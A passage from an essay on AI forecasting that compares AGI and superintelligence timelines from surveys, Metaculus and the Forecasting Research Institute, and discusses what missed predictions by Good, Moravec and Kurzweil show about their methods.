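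In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a different bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029, based on a list of practical tasks. One was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other people raised the stake to $500,000 but that Musk did not reply. Such tasks resemble an AI researcher's work more than small talk does, but the bet on the Turing test has the advantage that two people who disagreed both signed it.

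### What current forecasts measure

Most current forecasts are about AGI or human-level AI. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, and much of that range comes from differences in how the terms are defined.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date for an even chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events ought to come at about the same time, but the change of wording moved the date by 69 years. This gap and the survey's age are reasons for caution in quoting 2047 as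 the opinion of AI researchers.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so 2050 is roughly the year by which the experts give AGI a 40% chance. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

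Metaculus has two definitions, and both require a single system to pass every test. The "weakly general" system must pass a chat-based Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the harder conditions for a "general" system, which include a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores across many academic subjects and the assembly of a model Ferrari from written instructions.

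| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General" AI, including robot skills | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task better and cheaper | 2047 |
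| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation better and cheaper | 2116 |

The Metaculus dates also move quickly. In March 2026 the median for general AI was September 2032, so it moved almost two years closer in seven months.

None of these medians is the date of a singularity. A machine could meet any of the five definitions and never design a better machine, and the economy could absorb it without a sudden jump. Metaculus asks about the next step separately. Its forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from about eight months to nearly ten years. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The two questions have different forecasters (357 for the interval and about 1,900 for general AI), and medians can't simply be added. It is also just possible that superintelligence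 will arrive before a machine can assemble a toy car, which the general AI question requires.

Another group on Metaculus, of only 35 people, expects the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That is more than twice the present rate, but output would still take a little under ten years to double, while Hanson's test requires it to double in three months or less. On these figures, AGI could arrive when predicted without a singularity in his sense.

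### What a missed date proves

A missed date counts more heavily against a more confident forecaster. If *more probable than not* meant 60%, Good allowed a 40% chance that the century would end without his machine. Suppose a reader in 1965 found Good as believable as a sceptic who gave the machine a 5% chance. By 2001 she should have favoured the sceptic by a little over two to one. If Good had been 95% sure, she should have favoured the sceptic by nineteen to one. Readers can't make this calculation when an author gives no probability, which protects the author from criticism but makes the date less useful.

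A failed prediction can also show which part of a method was wrong. Vinge, Good and Moravec all reasoned largely from hardware, and Moravec's hardware forecast held up well, but they could not extrapolate how long people would take to find the right software. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of early predictions, reports that some AI pioneers thought it would be relatively easy to learn how the human mind works. One of them, Herbert Simon, claimed in 1957 that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The hardware method looked like a failure in 2006. It looks better now because AI improved enormously once researchers had far more computing power for training, though they used large data centres and not Moravec's $1,000 machine.

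The idea itself is harder to refute with a missed date. Good's argument that a sufficiently able machine could design a better one includes no date, so the failure of his 1978 prediction does not refute it. Bostrom argues in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that mistaken predictions are no reason to conclude that people will never build intelligent machines. That is right, but it also means that supporters can't treat repeatedly postponed dates as evidence for the idea. Von Foerster's population formula, by contrast, produced its date directly, so a miss counted against the formula itself.

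A predicted date can also turn out right even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test after engineers had worked out how the brain operates and copied it. The models that now pass short versions of the test learned from enormous amounts of text, and nobody had to understand the brain first. If one of them wins him the bet in 2029, he will deserve credit for the date, but the win will be little evidence for his theory of how machines would come to pass the test.
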